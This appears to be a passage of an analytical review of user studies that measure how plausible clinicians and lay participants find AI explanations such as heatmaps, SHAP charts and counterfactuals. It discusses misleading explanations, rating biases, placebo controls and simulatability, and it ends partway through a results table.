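Jin and colleagues argue that making explanations more plausible is an unreliable way to achieve the understanding, transparency or trust that people hope to gain from them.

Their argument about understanding uses the example of a model that tells bees from flies in photographs. A heatmap that marks the insect's body is easy to understand because people already know why the body matters. A heatmap that marks a flower is implausible and puzzling. If a caption adds that the model used the flower as a sign of a bee, people can understand the reasoning even though they think it is poor. Plausible features are therefore one way to make an explanation understandable, and describing implausible features more clearly is another.

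On transparency, Jin and colleagues largely repeat Jacovi and Goldberg's point that comparing an explanation with human knowledge cannot show how faithfully it describes the model.

The argument about trust depends on the difference between trusting one answer and trusting a system. A plausible explanation may encourage a doctor to accept the answer it accompanies. If the doctor later discovers that the system gives equally plausible explanations for its wrong answers, the doctor may stop trusting the whole system. The danger is greater if the doctor never discovers this. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes the same risk that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits the doctor's own understanding, even though the model's reasoning does not.

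Jin and colleagues support this part of the argument with a proof. In their simplified setting, a doctor either accepts the model's answer or relies on their own, and the chance of accepting depends only on how plausible the explanation is. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the result is a weighted average:

team accuracy = p × model's accuracy + (1 − p) × doctor's accuracy

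Here p is the share of the model's answers that the doctor accepts. If the model is 88% accurate, the doctor is 82% accurate and p = 0.5, the team is 85% accurate. No value of p can make the team more accurate than the model alone.

Real doctors also consider how sure they are of their own answer, which the proof leaves out. Before the surgeons in the trial had seen any heatmap, they adopted the model's grade in 36 of the 94 decisions where it was right and they were wrong (38%), but in only eight of the 50 where it was wrong and they were right (16%). Doctors can thus be selective about when to follow a model without seeing an explanation, though all 50 decisions came from two scans, so the difference may not hold more widely.

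A second theorem shows when the team can do better than either the doctor or the model alone. The doctor has to accept the model's right answers sufficiently more often than its wrong ones. Explanations can help if they look plausible beside right answers and implausible beside wrong ones. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend designing explanations whose plausibility tracks the quality of the answer.

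### Misleading explanations across 16 methods

Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading if it gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer. To count such cases, they scored each explanation's plausibility from 0 to 1 and subtracted the probability that the model had assigned to the correct grade. An explanation counted as misleading if the difference exceeded a set threshold. For example, if a heatmap had a plausibility of 0.8 and the model gave the correct grade a probability of only 0.05, the difference would be 0.75, far above the threshold.

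They applied this to heatmaps from 16 methods for 370 predictions made by five similarly trained models on the same 74 brain scans. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations, with a high rank correlation between the two. They concluded that choosing a method for its plausibility makes misleading explanations more likely.

The analysis measured plausibility as the share of highlighted features inside a tumour outline, without ratings from doctors. A heatmap that marked the tumour could therefore score well even when the model predicted the wrong grade. A surgeon might score it lower because the marked features suggest the other grade. The 35 surgeons rated only SmoothGrad heatmaps, so it's unclear from their ratings whether the pattern holds across methods.

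The correlation also follows partly from the definition. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, including the same 39 or so errors. If a method gets higher plausibility scores on all predictions, more of its explanations of those errors will pass the threshold. This would happen even if the method helped doctors recognise mistakes.

The number of misleading explanations is not enough to choose between methods, as the hypothetical examples below show. The model is again 88% accurate and the doctor 82%. The doctor accepts the model's answer whenever the heatmap is plausible, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's.

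| | Plausible when the model is right | Plausible when it is wrong | Misleading explanations per 1,000 scans | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20% | 15% | 18 | 84% |
| Method B | 90% | 30% | 36 | 93% |

Method B produces twice as many misleading explanations, but its heatmaps separate right answers from wrong ones much better. It is therefore the better method by the second theorem. Researchers should report how often explanations are plausible both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

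Existing heatmap methods seem to give at best a weak warning of a model's errors. Jin and colleagues cite their earlier work on two medical tasks, in which computed plausibility did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. In another of their studies of tumour grading, plausibility correlated with the quality of the model's decision at about 0.3 to 0.4.

They also note that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness, which could affect the correlation. The five most faithful methods showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a useful test.

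Scan 270 is the trial's best candidate for a misleading explanation. The dataset labels the tumour as lower-grade, but the model predicted glioblastoma, and the heatmap's average rating was 6.65. However, all 29 surgeons who read the scan also chose glioblastoma at every stage. The tumour had an irregular shape, a bright rim and a core that suggested dead tissue, all typical of glioblastoma. The researchers suspect an error in the label or the biopsy but could not check because the data were anonymous.

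If the label is wrong, the surgeons were praising a reasonable explanation of a correct answer. The model's other two errors had average ratings of 5.07 and 4.13, both below the overall average of 6.12. The heatmaps may have helped reveal these errors, or most surgeons may have disagreed with the model's grades and marked down its heatmaps as a result. One person changing a single label can therefore alter what the trial appears to show about misleading explanations.

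### Reasons to keep measuring plausibility

Other researchers still consider plausibility desirable. *Unifying VXAI* includes it among its criteria because it can make explanations easier to accept and interpret. Easier interpretation is a good reason to want plausibility, but easier acceptance is a benefit only if the model's answer is correct.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and argues that users may gain more from an explanation that fits their situation than from an exact account of the algorithm. The people interviewed for the paper wanted concrete examples related to care and did not ask how the algorithm worked. But one of the AI experts interviewed warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine. Users' requests are good evidence of how to present an explanation, but a poor reason to misdescribe the model.

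The objection is weaker when the aim is to judge an argument. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes criteria for evaluating written explanations, lets evaluators mark down a justification if they find its evidence implausible. *Rubrik's Cube* acknowledges that others had advised against plausibility as a criterion, but includes it so that readers can reject bad evidence. Readers can do this without knowing how the writer, human or machine, arrived at the text.

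Jin and colleagues also see a use for plausibility as an intermediate measurement, judged by how well it predicts something else. If researchers want explanations to help doctors find a model's mistakes, they can calculate how strongly low plausibility is associated with wrong answers and prefer the methods with the strongest association. If they want to find biases, they can train a model to use a known irrelevant clue and check whether its explanations become less plausible when it relies on that clue. Jin and colleagues recommend confirming the results with human participants, because a calculated score only approximates how people interpret explanations.

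### Low agreement as a warning about the model

A plausibility rating depends on both the model and the method that explains it, so researchers need to decide which of the two they are testing. If they use the same method to explain two models, a higher rating may mean that one model has learned features that doctors consider relevant. The ophthalmologists who rated three heatmap methods for one retinal model were comparing methods instead, and in that case a higher rating may only mean that one method produces a more agreeable picture.

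*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that relies on texture where people would look at an object's shape. A faithful method that reveals this will get a lower plausibility score. The lower score is unfair as a grade for the method, but it may give a developer a useful warning about the model.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites a stronger view, that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable only tests the model's accuracy. Scan 325 is an exception. The model graded it correctly and 93% of the surgeons agreed in the end, but they gave its heatmap, which had coloured areas outside the tumour, the lowest average rating in the trial (3.13). Surgeons could evidently accept the model's grade while objecting to its explanation, so their ratings measured more than agreement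 with the grade.

One interviewed surgeon used heatmaps in this way. Colour outside the tumour made the surgeon distrust the model even if its grade was correct, but the surgeon found it reassuring to be able to see the problem. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users want to understand how a model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is right, and that pursuing plausibility is therefore an ethical issue. A developer who adjusted the explanations until surgeons liked them would have hidden the fault this surgeon noticed.

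The surgeon's conclusion about the model is sound only if the heatmap is faithful. SmoothGrad did relatively well in the removal test, but that result was an average over many scans, so it doesn't guarantee that the heatmap for scan 325 is faithful. Researchers could check this by replacing the coloured tissue outside the tumour with ordinary-looking tissue and running the model again. An unchanged prediction would not prove the heatmap wrong, though, because the tumour alone might be enough to produce that prediction.

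## Heart clinicians interviewed about attribution charts

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, relied mainly on interviews, whereas the neurosurgery trial used a few to help interpret its ratings. They showed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany a SHAP chart and two other explanations of the same prediction, and asked open questions about each. The answers reveal misunderstandings that a score would have hidden, but are harder to turn into a measure of plausibility.

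### One patient and three explanations

The participants were twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist, with between 1 and 43 years of experience. Eight had never used AI at work. The group looked at a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk of decompensation, a worsening of heart failure that often leads to a hospital stay. Haas and colleagues had only 173 sets of results for developing the model. They say it is unfit for clinical use and served only to produce realistic explanations.

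| Explanation | What it shows |
|---|---|
| SHAP chart | A bar for each blood value's contribution to the risk |
| Counterfactuals | A table of three scenarios with changed blood values and the resulting risks |
| Anchor | A rule with thresholds for two blood values that puts the patient in the high-risk band |

The interviewer introduced the prototype and the patient, then briefly explained how to read each explanation before asking about it. The questions covered seven topics, including comprehension, completeness, usefulness and trust. The order of the explanations rotated from one interview to the next. At the end, the participants ranked the explanations, and 12 of the 15 put the SHAP chart first.

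Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years of experience, had checked the case and the explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews. This avoids wasting specialists' time on implausible explanations, but it also makes agreement more likely, as the experts' list of approved features did in the epilepsy study. Because the interviews covered only one patient, they can't show how clinicians would react to a chart that included an odd reason.

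### Counting what people said

Haas and colleagues transcribed and coded the interviews. They took some codes from the interview topics and added others after reading the transcripts, including one for remarks that an explanation matched the clinician's own reasoning. Two researchers independently coded eight interviews, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815, then settled their differences and divided the other seven between them. This alpha measures agreement between the coders, not between the clinicians.

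The table shows the number of mentions for four codes, with the number of people who made them in brackets.

| Code | SHAP chart | Counterfactuals | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped understanding | 18 (14) | 16 (12) | 12 (10) |
| Meaning unclear | 11 (7) | 8 (6) | 4 (4) |
| Matched own reasoning | 13 (10) | 11 (8) | 4 (4) |
| Too simple or self-evident | – | – | 13 (10) |

It is good practice to publish both the number of mentions and the number of people who made them, because a talkative participant can produce several mentions. For example, nine critical remarks about the usefulness of the counterfactuals came from five people. The two counts are easy to confuse. In one passage, Haas and colleagues write that eleven respondents found the anchor incomplete, but their table shows eleven mentions by ten people.

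Of the 15 participants, 14 said the SHAP chart helped them understand the prediction, and seven were unsure what something in it meant, so at least six must have been in both groups. If participants had each given only a single rating for understanding, it would have been impossible to tell from the rating whether they had read the chart correctly.

Ten of the 15 participants were counted under "matched own reasoning", but none of the planned questions asked about this. The other five may have agreed without saying so, or disagreed, so the count is not a plausibility score. The paper does not separately count clinicians who said that an explanation contradicted their reasoning.

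Such a comparison can be misleading, as the anchor shows. Only four people said it matched their reasoning, but ten criticised it as too simple or self-evident. The internist said, "I already knew that," which is a complaint about usefulness from someone who agreed with the content. The anchor was therefore probably more plausible to these clinicians than its four mentions suggest.

Haas and colleagues found no substantially new codes after the 13th interview. This suggests that a few more interviews about the same patient would have added few new opinions. The finding doesn't show how common each opinion is among heart specialists.

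### What a comment adds to a score

One nurse wanted the SHAP chart to include normal ranges, and a cardiologist wanted to see how the blood values had changed over time. Another objected that the counterfactuals included a sodium level "incompatible with life". All three might have given a rating of 2, even though the first two wanted more information and the third rejected the content.

Written comments can reveal such differences with less effort. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave LIME an average of 3.1 out of 5, and one commented that it was too technical for routine use without more support. The comment contains no objection to the reasons LIME gave, which suggests that training or a simpler display would help.

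But with written comments, researchers can't ask experts what they meant. In a survey about psychosis risk described in *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one expert wrote that they were unsure whether the system had received a full transcript or only a summary. An interviewer could have told the expert which it was and asked whether this changed their opinion.

The questions also determine what people comment on. Fong and colleagues asked about changes to the graphs, changes to the text, and other ways to improve the explanations, but they didn't ask directly about the model's reasons. The most common theme in the 20 comments was a preference for graphs combined with text (six comments). We can't conclude from these comments that the experts had few objections to the model's reasons.

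### What instructions need to cover

A cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." The axis labels and units confused others. A brief explanation cleared this up, and Haas and colleagues concluded that clinicians need practical guidance more than technical detail.

Practical guidance still has to prevent some natural mistakes. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, SHAP gives a fever and a cough +1 each, for a score of 2. If the fever went away, the score would rise to 5, the score for a cough alone, but a reader might expect it to fall by 1.

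*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes similar misreadings by a doctor who sees a SHAP value for a patient's age. The doctor may assume that similar patients get similar SHAP values, or that if the SHAP value for age rises with age, the model's output must rise too. The second assumption can fail because a change in age may also alter the SHAP values of other features. Such mistakes could affect treatment, since one of the heart clinicians said they would consider the SHAP chart when deciding medication doses.

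Instructions should also specify whose reasoning the expert is judging, which the blood-cell and retinal surveys handled differently, and what the chart cannot show. Nine of the heart clinicians spoke positively about the SHAP chart as a guide to the prediction's accuracy, but a SHAP chart contains no information about how often the model is right. They could only have inferred accuracy from how sensible the reasons looked. A plausible explanation of a wrong answer is dangerous because people make this inference.

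Experts therefore need to know that the model can be wrong. Praise for the model can also raise their ratings. In a questionnaire for 28 clinical experts, Fong and colleagues called their system "very exciting" and said its accuracy was above 90%. The questionnaire didn't mention that about 84% of the transcripts in the dataset came from people at high risk, so labeling everyone high risk would have been about 84% accurate. The experts were comparing seven ways of presenting the same model's reasons, so the praise probably did more to raise all the ratings than to change their order.

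Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) came closer to neutral instructions in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. Six clinicians compared SHAP charts from two models that predict survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Only one model was constrained by rules based on clinicians' expectations, such as that a higher cancer stage never improves predicted survival. The clinicians did not know how the models differed, and each model's chart appeared on the left or right at random.

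In their instructions, Vallon and colleagues told the clinicians that the study was about aligning models with clinical experience, which hints that the better chart is the one closer to what a clinician would expect. The clinicians did choose the rule-following model more often when the two charts differed more (p = 0.031). It would have been safer to tell them only that the study compared two models.

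### Spoken and written instructions

Written or recorded instructions give every participant the same words, and other researchers can check them for bias. Readers can see the praise in the psychosis questionnaire because Fong and colleagues printed the text. A spoken introduction can vary between interviewers, and from one interview to the next, without readers of the published paper knowing.

However, people can understand the same question differently, even when it is worded identically. Conrad and Schober describe a trade-off in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*. Interviewers who may clarify a question can give everyone the same understanding of it, but researchers then lose control over exactly what each interviewer says. In a national survey, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found that letting interviewers clarify questions freely improved the answers without substantially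 increasing the differences between interviewers (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*).

This finding may not carry over to plausibility ratings. *Conversational interviewing and the comprehension of opinion questions* (Hubbard, Antoun and Conrad, 2012) pointed out that earlier research had shown the benefits for questions about facts and behaviour, but not for questions about opinions. An interviewer can explain what "work for pay" means without influencing whether someone has a job. But explaining why a SHAP chart gives haemoglobin a long bar may itself persuade the clinician that the bar makes sense.

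The interviewer's role can also bias participants' answers. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore for *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* and found that people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer technology they believed the interviewer had developed. One of the two people who interviewed the heart clinicians had helped to develop the prototype. If the participants knew this, they may have been too kind about the whole system, although politeness wouldn't easily explain why they preferred SHAP to the other two explanations.

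Researchers can get most of the benefits of both forms by giving everyone the same instructions and then testing whether they understood. The prostate cancer study did this with a 10-minute video and ten questions, such as which feature mattered most to the model in an example chart. Anyone who got a question wrong had to read a detailed explanation before starting. Researchers can limit any further help to how to read the chart, and record what they tell participants.

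### A guess made after seeing the answer

One cardiologist said of the SHAP chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The cardiologist said this after seeing the chart, and there is no record of an earlier guess. The claim is still easy to believe because the top feature was NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain and that a standard blood test for heart failure measures.

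People's memories of their own expectations tend to shift towards what they have since learned. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants stated their expectations, learned the outcome, and then tried to recall what they had expected. Their recollections shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points on average. The same participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable than before, so memory can drift even when people don't feel that they knew the outcome all along.

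Doctors have a similar problem when they review old cases for diagnostic errors. According to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis was at the time. The cardiologist's remark, "would have guessed", may be weaker evidence than a distorted memory, since the cardiologist may never have made a guess.

The rotating order adds another complication, because many participants saw the counterfactuals or the anchor for the same patient before the SHAP chart, and these revealed some of the blood values that mattered to the model.

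Each clinician could have ranked the seven blood values in about a minute before seeing any explanation. The ranking would also have been a stricter test than the top feature alone, because a random guess has a 1 in 7 chance of naming the top value but only a 1 in 210 chance of naming the top three in order. Most heart specialists would probably put NT-proBNP first, so their other choices would show more about how closely the model's explanation matched their own reasoning. The epilepsy doctors' written reasons served the same purpose but were less structured.

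### Specialty, experience and low agreement

The study of hospitalisation predictions, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, the same instructions by recorded video. Five were specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each judged ten patients with COVID-19, for whom models had predicted either hospital admission or care at home. The explanations were a SHAP chart, a decision tree and a diagram of a Bayesian network.

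The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but not that half of them were. They agreed with 86% of the 100 predictions, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. A general warning was evidently not enough to make them sceptical. However, a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and some of these patients may have been borderline cases. The researchers also showed the correct predictions first, which may have built trust before the clinicians saw any wrong ones.

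The ratings covered understandability and help with decisions, so they don't measure plausibility directly. The researchers attribute the low agreement within pairs (every weighted kappa was below 0.4) to the subjectivity of such judgements. But every pair had one specialist from each field, matched by years of experience. Two emergency doctors might have agreed more, but the study included no same-field pairs to test this.

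Kappa may also have been low because the researchers calculated it separately for each type of explanation. Ten SHAP charts in the same layout may all be about equally easy to read, which leaves little real variation for a pair of raters to agree on. The ten clinicians who found LIME too technical reached an alpha of 0.71, but they were rating four different kinds of explanation, which makes agreement about the better and worse ones easier to detect.

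Ratings of the Bayesian network differed significantly by specialty and by experience, while ratings of SHAP and the decision tree did not. For understandability, the difference between specialties had a p-value below 0.001, but a rank test on one average per clinician, with five clinicians in each group, cannot give a p-value below about 0.008. The researchers must therefore have treated each clinician's ten ratings as independent observations, so one or two clinicians who disliked the network could have produced much of the difference.

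Comments can also help explain preferences. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP for 72% of their cases, compared with 44% for the emergency doctors, who chose the decision tree for another 36%. An emergency doctor who thought aloud during the survey said that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency medicine. This is one person's opinion, but it gives future researchers a specific idea to test. The researchers suspect that the Bayesian network got low ratings partly because the video explained it poorly, a problem that an interviewer might have noticed.

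### Disliking a heatmap or disagreeing with it

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 doctors and medical students to rate several kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, including bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the suspected problem. About 15% of the participants were students.

| Average rating out of 5 | Heatmap | Bounding box | No explanation |
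|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 2.73 | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| Complete | 2.03 | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Speeds up diagnosis | 2.06 | 3.36 | 2.64 |
| Usable in practice | 2.42 | 3.55 | 2.64 |

The heatmap scored lower than no explanation on three of the four questions. None of the questions was about whether it marked the right area, so the results provide little evidence about its plausibility. They also don't isolate the effect of the display. In the published examples, the heatmap explains a diagnosis of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and the box explains a diagnosis of pneumothorax (air around the lung). If the survey used different images for the two displays, one display may have been paired with an easier case.

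A cleaner experiment would show the same X-ray with the same region marked in both ways, and include some clearly wrong regions. The ratings might look like this hypothetical example.

| | Right region | Wrong region |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Heatmap | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Here, using a box instead of a heatmap adds 1 point, whichever region it marks, and marking the right region adds 2 points in either display. A study that compared only a heatmap of the right region with a box around the wrong one would show the heatmap ahead by 1 point, but not that people found boxes easier to use.

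Experiments that separate the two suggest that display can matter a lot. *CHiRPE* built all seven of its formats from SHAP scores for the same model. Five experts rated how clinically intuitive each format was, and the average ratings ranged from 1.8 out of 7 for a bar chart of single words to 6.2 for a graph of symptoms with a written summary. But the summary contained sentences and a quotation from the patient's interview, which a language model had selected or rewritten. The experts may have been responding to this extra evidence as well as to the format.

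*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested two attribution methods, SHAP and a form of occlusion, with members of the public and medical students. A preference for text probably explained much of why occlusion's explanations initially seemed more understandable and trustworthy. When the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for occlusion as text over SHAP as a chart.

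Preferences also differ between professions. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred colour heatmaps for chest X-rays, while 69% of radiologists preferred greyscale ones. If a plausibility study shows colour heatmaps to both groups, lower ratings from the radiologists could reflect their preference for greyscale. Researchers can check by asking each expert separately whether the marked area is relevant and whether the display makes it easy to see.

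## Whether high ratings show that an explanation is accurate or useful

Specialists who rate an explanation rarely know how faithful it is, so they can only judge whether it looks right. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave 22 doctors and 22 computer science students a faithfulness score beside each heatmap. They concluded that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, while experts base theirs on whether the heatmap agrees with what they know. The results support the claim about experts much better than the claim about laypeople.

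### Doctors and students with a faithfulness score

The participants were doctors and students, and each group was expert in two of the three tasks. The first task was to tell pneumonia from a pneumothorax on chest X-rays, which the doctors had learned in medical school and the students had not. The second was to tell male monarch butterflies from females, which the researchers taught only to the students. They taught both groups the third task, telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species.

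Each task had four images. The participants classified an image, saw a heatmap and a score for a model's prediction, and said whether they would recommend the model. Han and colleagues converted the five answers to numbers from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). They drew the heatmaps by hand to mark either the relevant area or an irrelevant one, and invented scores that were very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). They told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

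The table shows how much the average answer changed on the X-rays.

| Difference between the explanations | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, high score | 0.23 | 1.81 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant area, low score | 0 | 1.11 |
| High instead of low score, relevant area | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High instead of low score, irrelevant area | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The students hardly reacted to anything, and none of their four effects was significant. If anything, the doctors paid more attention to the faithfulness score than the students. The doctors' 0.82-point effect had a p-value of 0.0026, which narrowly misses the threshold of 0.0014 for 36 tests (0.05/36). The paper gives this threshold as 0.0001, probably by mistake.

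The best evidence that laypeople use the score comes from the butterfly images, for which the doctors were the laypeople. When the heatmap marked an irrelevant area, doctors who had not learned to tell the sexes apart rated the model 0.8 points higher when the score was high than when it was low (p = 0.0008). When the heatmap marked the relevant area, the difference was 0.45 points and did not pass the corrected significance threshold.

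The effect of knowledge is more consistent. The marked area changed the doctors' answers by no more than 0.25 points when they judged sex, which they had not been taught to do, but by 0.95 to 1.25 points when they told the two species apart after a short lesson. The students reacted just as strongly to the marked area in both tasks they had been taught. So once people have some relevant knowledge, they rely on whether the marked area matches it, even if they have no medical degree.

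The published analysis has some problems. For the doctors, the test statistics for the effect of the marked area are the same for the X-rays as for the two species, although the average effects differ, so at least one pair is probably a copying error. Han and colleagues say they kept only the students who had misclassified all four images. A student who guessed would get all four wrong only once in 16 times, but the students' X-ray averages match fractions of 22 (5/22, 7/22 and 2/22), so the analysis seems to include all of them. Each combination of area and score appeared on just one image per task, so some of the differences may be due to the images.

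### When a match should count

Han and colleagues asked the doctors about the model rather than the explanation. If a faithful heatmap shows that a model relied on the wrong part of the chest, a doctor has good reason to reject the model. The 1.81-point effect is therefore mostly sensible, although Han and colleagues call the doctors' reliance on the marked area a cognitive bias.

The 1.11-point effect is harder to defend. With a score of around 0.05, the heatmap gives almost no information about what the model used, so the area it marks shouldn't matter. But the low score reduced the effect of the marked area by only about 40%.

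Some doctors may not have understood or believed the score. Han and colleagues developed it themselves and don't mention testing whether participants understood it. One doctor wrote that seeing the heatmaps was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the score. A student who had used the score for the X-rays explained, "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

In most plausibility studies, experts see no such score and have even less reason to discount a convincing heatmap.

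### Placebo explanations

Researchers can include a control explanation, like the random atom map in the Bayer survey, to find out how much a result depends on an explanation's content. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used one in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, a study of 796 novices, rather than experts, on Mechanical Turk. They called it a placebo explanation because it looked like the others but contained no information about the model.

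Each participant saw ten pairs of bar charts that explained how two models had predicted the price of an Airbnb listing, and chose the model they expected to be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer. Some participants saw SHAP charts, some saw the weights of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso regression), and some saw bars of random length.

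| Correct choices | Overall | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random bars | 54.8% | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 55.1% | 46.7% |

SHAP's overall result is 11.6 points better than guessing but only 6.8 points better than the random bars. Without that control, a reader would have credited SHAP with the full 11.6 points.

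Dinu and colleagues suggest that people did better than chance with random bars because they used each model's error for the listing, which was also on the screen. Someone who always chose the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which almost exactly matches people's results. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their instructions had told people not to choose this way. If it is right, the ridge charts with 27 features made people's choices worse by drawing them away from the errors, which were a more useful clue.

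*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both ratings and choices. Its 189 online participants had to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim their US Social Security pension. After each practice question, one group got no explanation, one got an empty explanation, and one got an informative one. For a person who should wait until 70, the empty explanation stated only that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative one said that the person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments.

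People who had read informative explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average when they answered new questions without help, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones. But both groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. Shymanski and colleagues tested for equivalence and narrowly ruled out a difference of half a point on the seven-point scale (p = 0.048).

The wording of the questions probably contributed to this. One of the three satisfaction statements was "I enjoyed the AI agent", which has little to do with the quality of its reasons. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, informative ones scored somewhat higher, but the experiment could not establish that the ratings were either different or equivalent.

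Experts may also be harder to satisfy with an empty explanation. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that subjective ratings are more informative when the raters know the task. For instance, ten of the 15 heart clinicians criticised a simple rule as too basic or self-evident, even though it was about the right blood values.

Different controls test different things. For a chart that explains a patient's risk of heart failure, researchers could choose from these:

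| Control | Example | What a high rating would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Bars of random length | Experts approve of almost any chart |
| Borrowed | The chart of another patient | Experts don't check the chart against the patient |
| Empty | "The blood values indicate a high risk" | Experts accept a restatement as a reason |
| Plausible but false | Textbook risk factors, chosen without using the model | Experts can't detect unfaithfulness |

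Experts can usually reject a chart of random bars easily, so a much higher rating for the real chart is only weak evidence in its favor. The plausible but false control is the hardest to outscore, as the results for the program that matched phrases to medical code descriptions showed.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call explanations that are plausible but unfaithful "bogus explanations". They compared the effect of giving people bogus explanations with that of giving them none. Participants guessed whether a Eurovision song had won or lost, a task that needs no specialist training, and tended to follow their own intuition.

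### Belief bias

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, the argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, although its second premise is false. People call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, which has a true conclusion.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, examined whether belief bias affects comparisons of attribution methods. They recruited 123 people on Mechanical Turk to predict how a model would answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. One model usually gave sensible answers. The researchers had trained another to answer with the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears. Some participants saw highlights on the words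 that mattered most to the model according to plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and others saw no highlights.

| Correct predictions of the model's answer | Sensible model | Odd model |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without highlights, people asked to predict the odd model's answers gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. They kept doing this even though they saw the model's answer after every question.

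The ranking of the two methods also depended on the model. Integrated Gradients was five points better for the sensible model, but plain gradients were 11 points better for the odd one, which a study of only the sensible model would have missed. González and colleagues conclude that evaluations need cases where people cannot succeed by relying on their beliefs.

The reversal could have causes other than belief bias. The two models also worked differently, so plain gradients may have described the odd model more accurately. The highlights could also have given away the answer, since they marked the words that influenced where it began and ended. A person could then predict the answer without understanding why the model chose it.

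In another experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When they compared the sensible model with the odd one, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with Integrated Gradients, which is not a significant difference. A large difference between the methods appeared only when the odd model was replaced with a weaker but still fairly sensible one. People were then right 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with Integrated Gradients.

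None of these participants was an expert, and González and colleagues think engineers might make better use of Integrated Gradients. The risk could be greater for doctors, because they have stronger beliefs about what information a model should use.

### Ratings and the ability to predict a model

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing its explanations. It tests whether people have learned something about the model, whereas a rating records only what they think of the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured both with undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The results come from 2,166 predictions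 in 39 test sessions.

In the *forward* test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw a case and the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one. In both tests, the gain in accuracy between rounds measures how much the explanations helped.

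Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so students could not score well just by answering each case correctly. Hase and Bansal also kept the explained examples separate from the forward test cases, so that an explanation could not reveal the answer. González and colleagues object that people then have to remember what they learned, and may rely on their own beliefs if they can't. Some of the students did report that this was difficult.

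The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 in answer to "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The table compares the average ratings with the gains in percentage points. The prototype method shows a similar known example, the decision boundary method shows edits that would change the output, and the composite method combines the other four methods.

| Method | Reviews: rating | Reviews: gain | Income: rating | Income: gain |
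|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 1.0 | 5.36 | 11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | 1.7 | 4.99 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | 3.7 | 4.20 | 1.7 |
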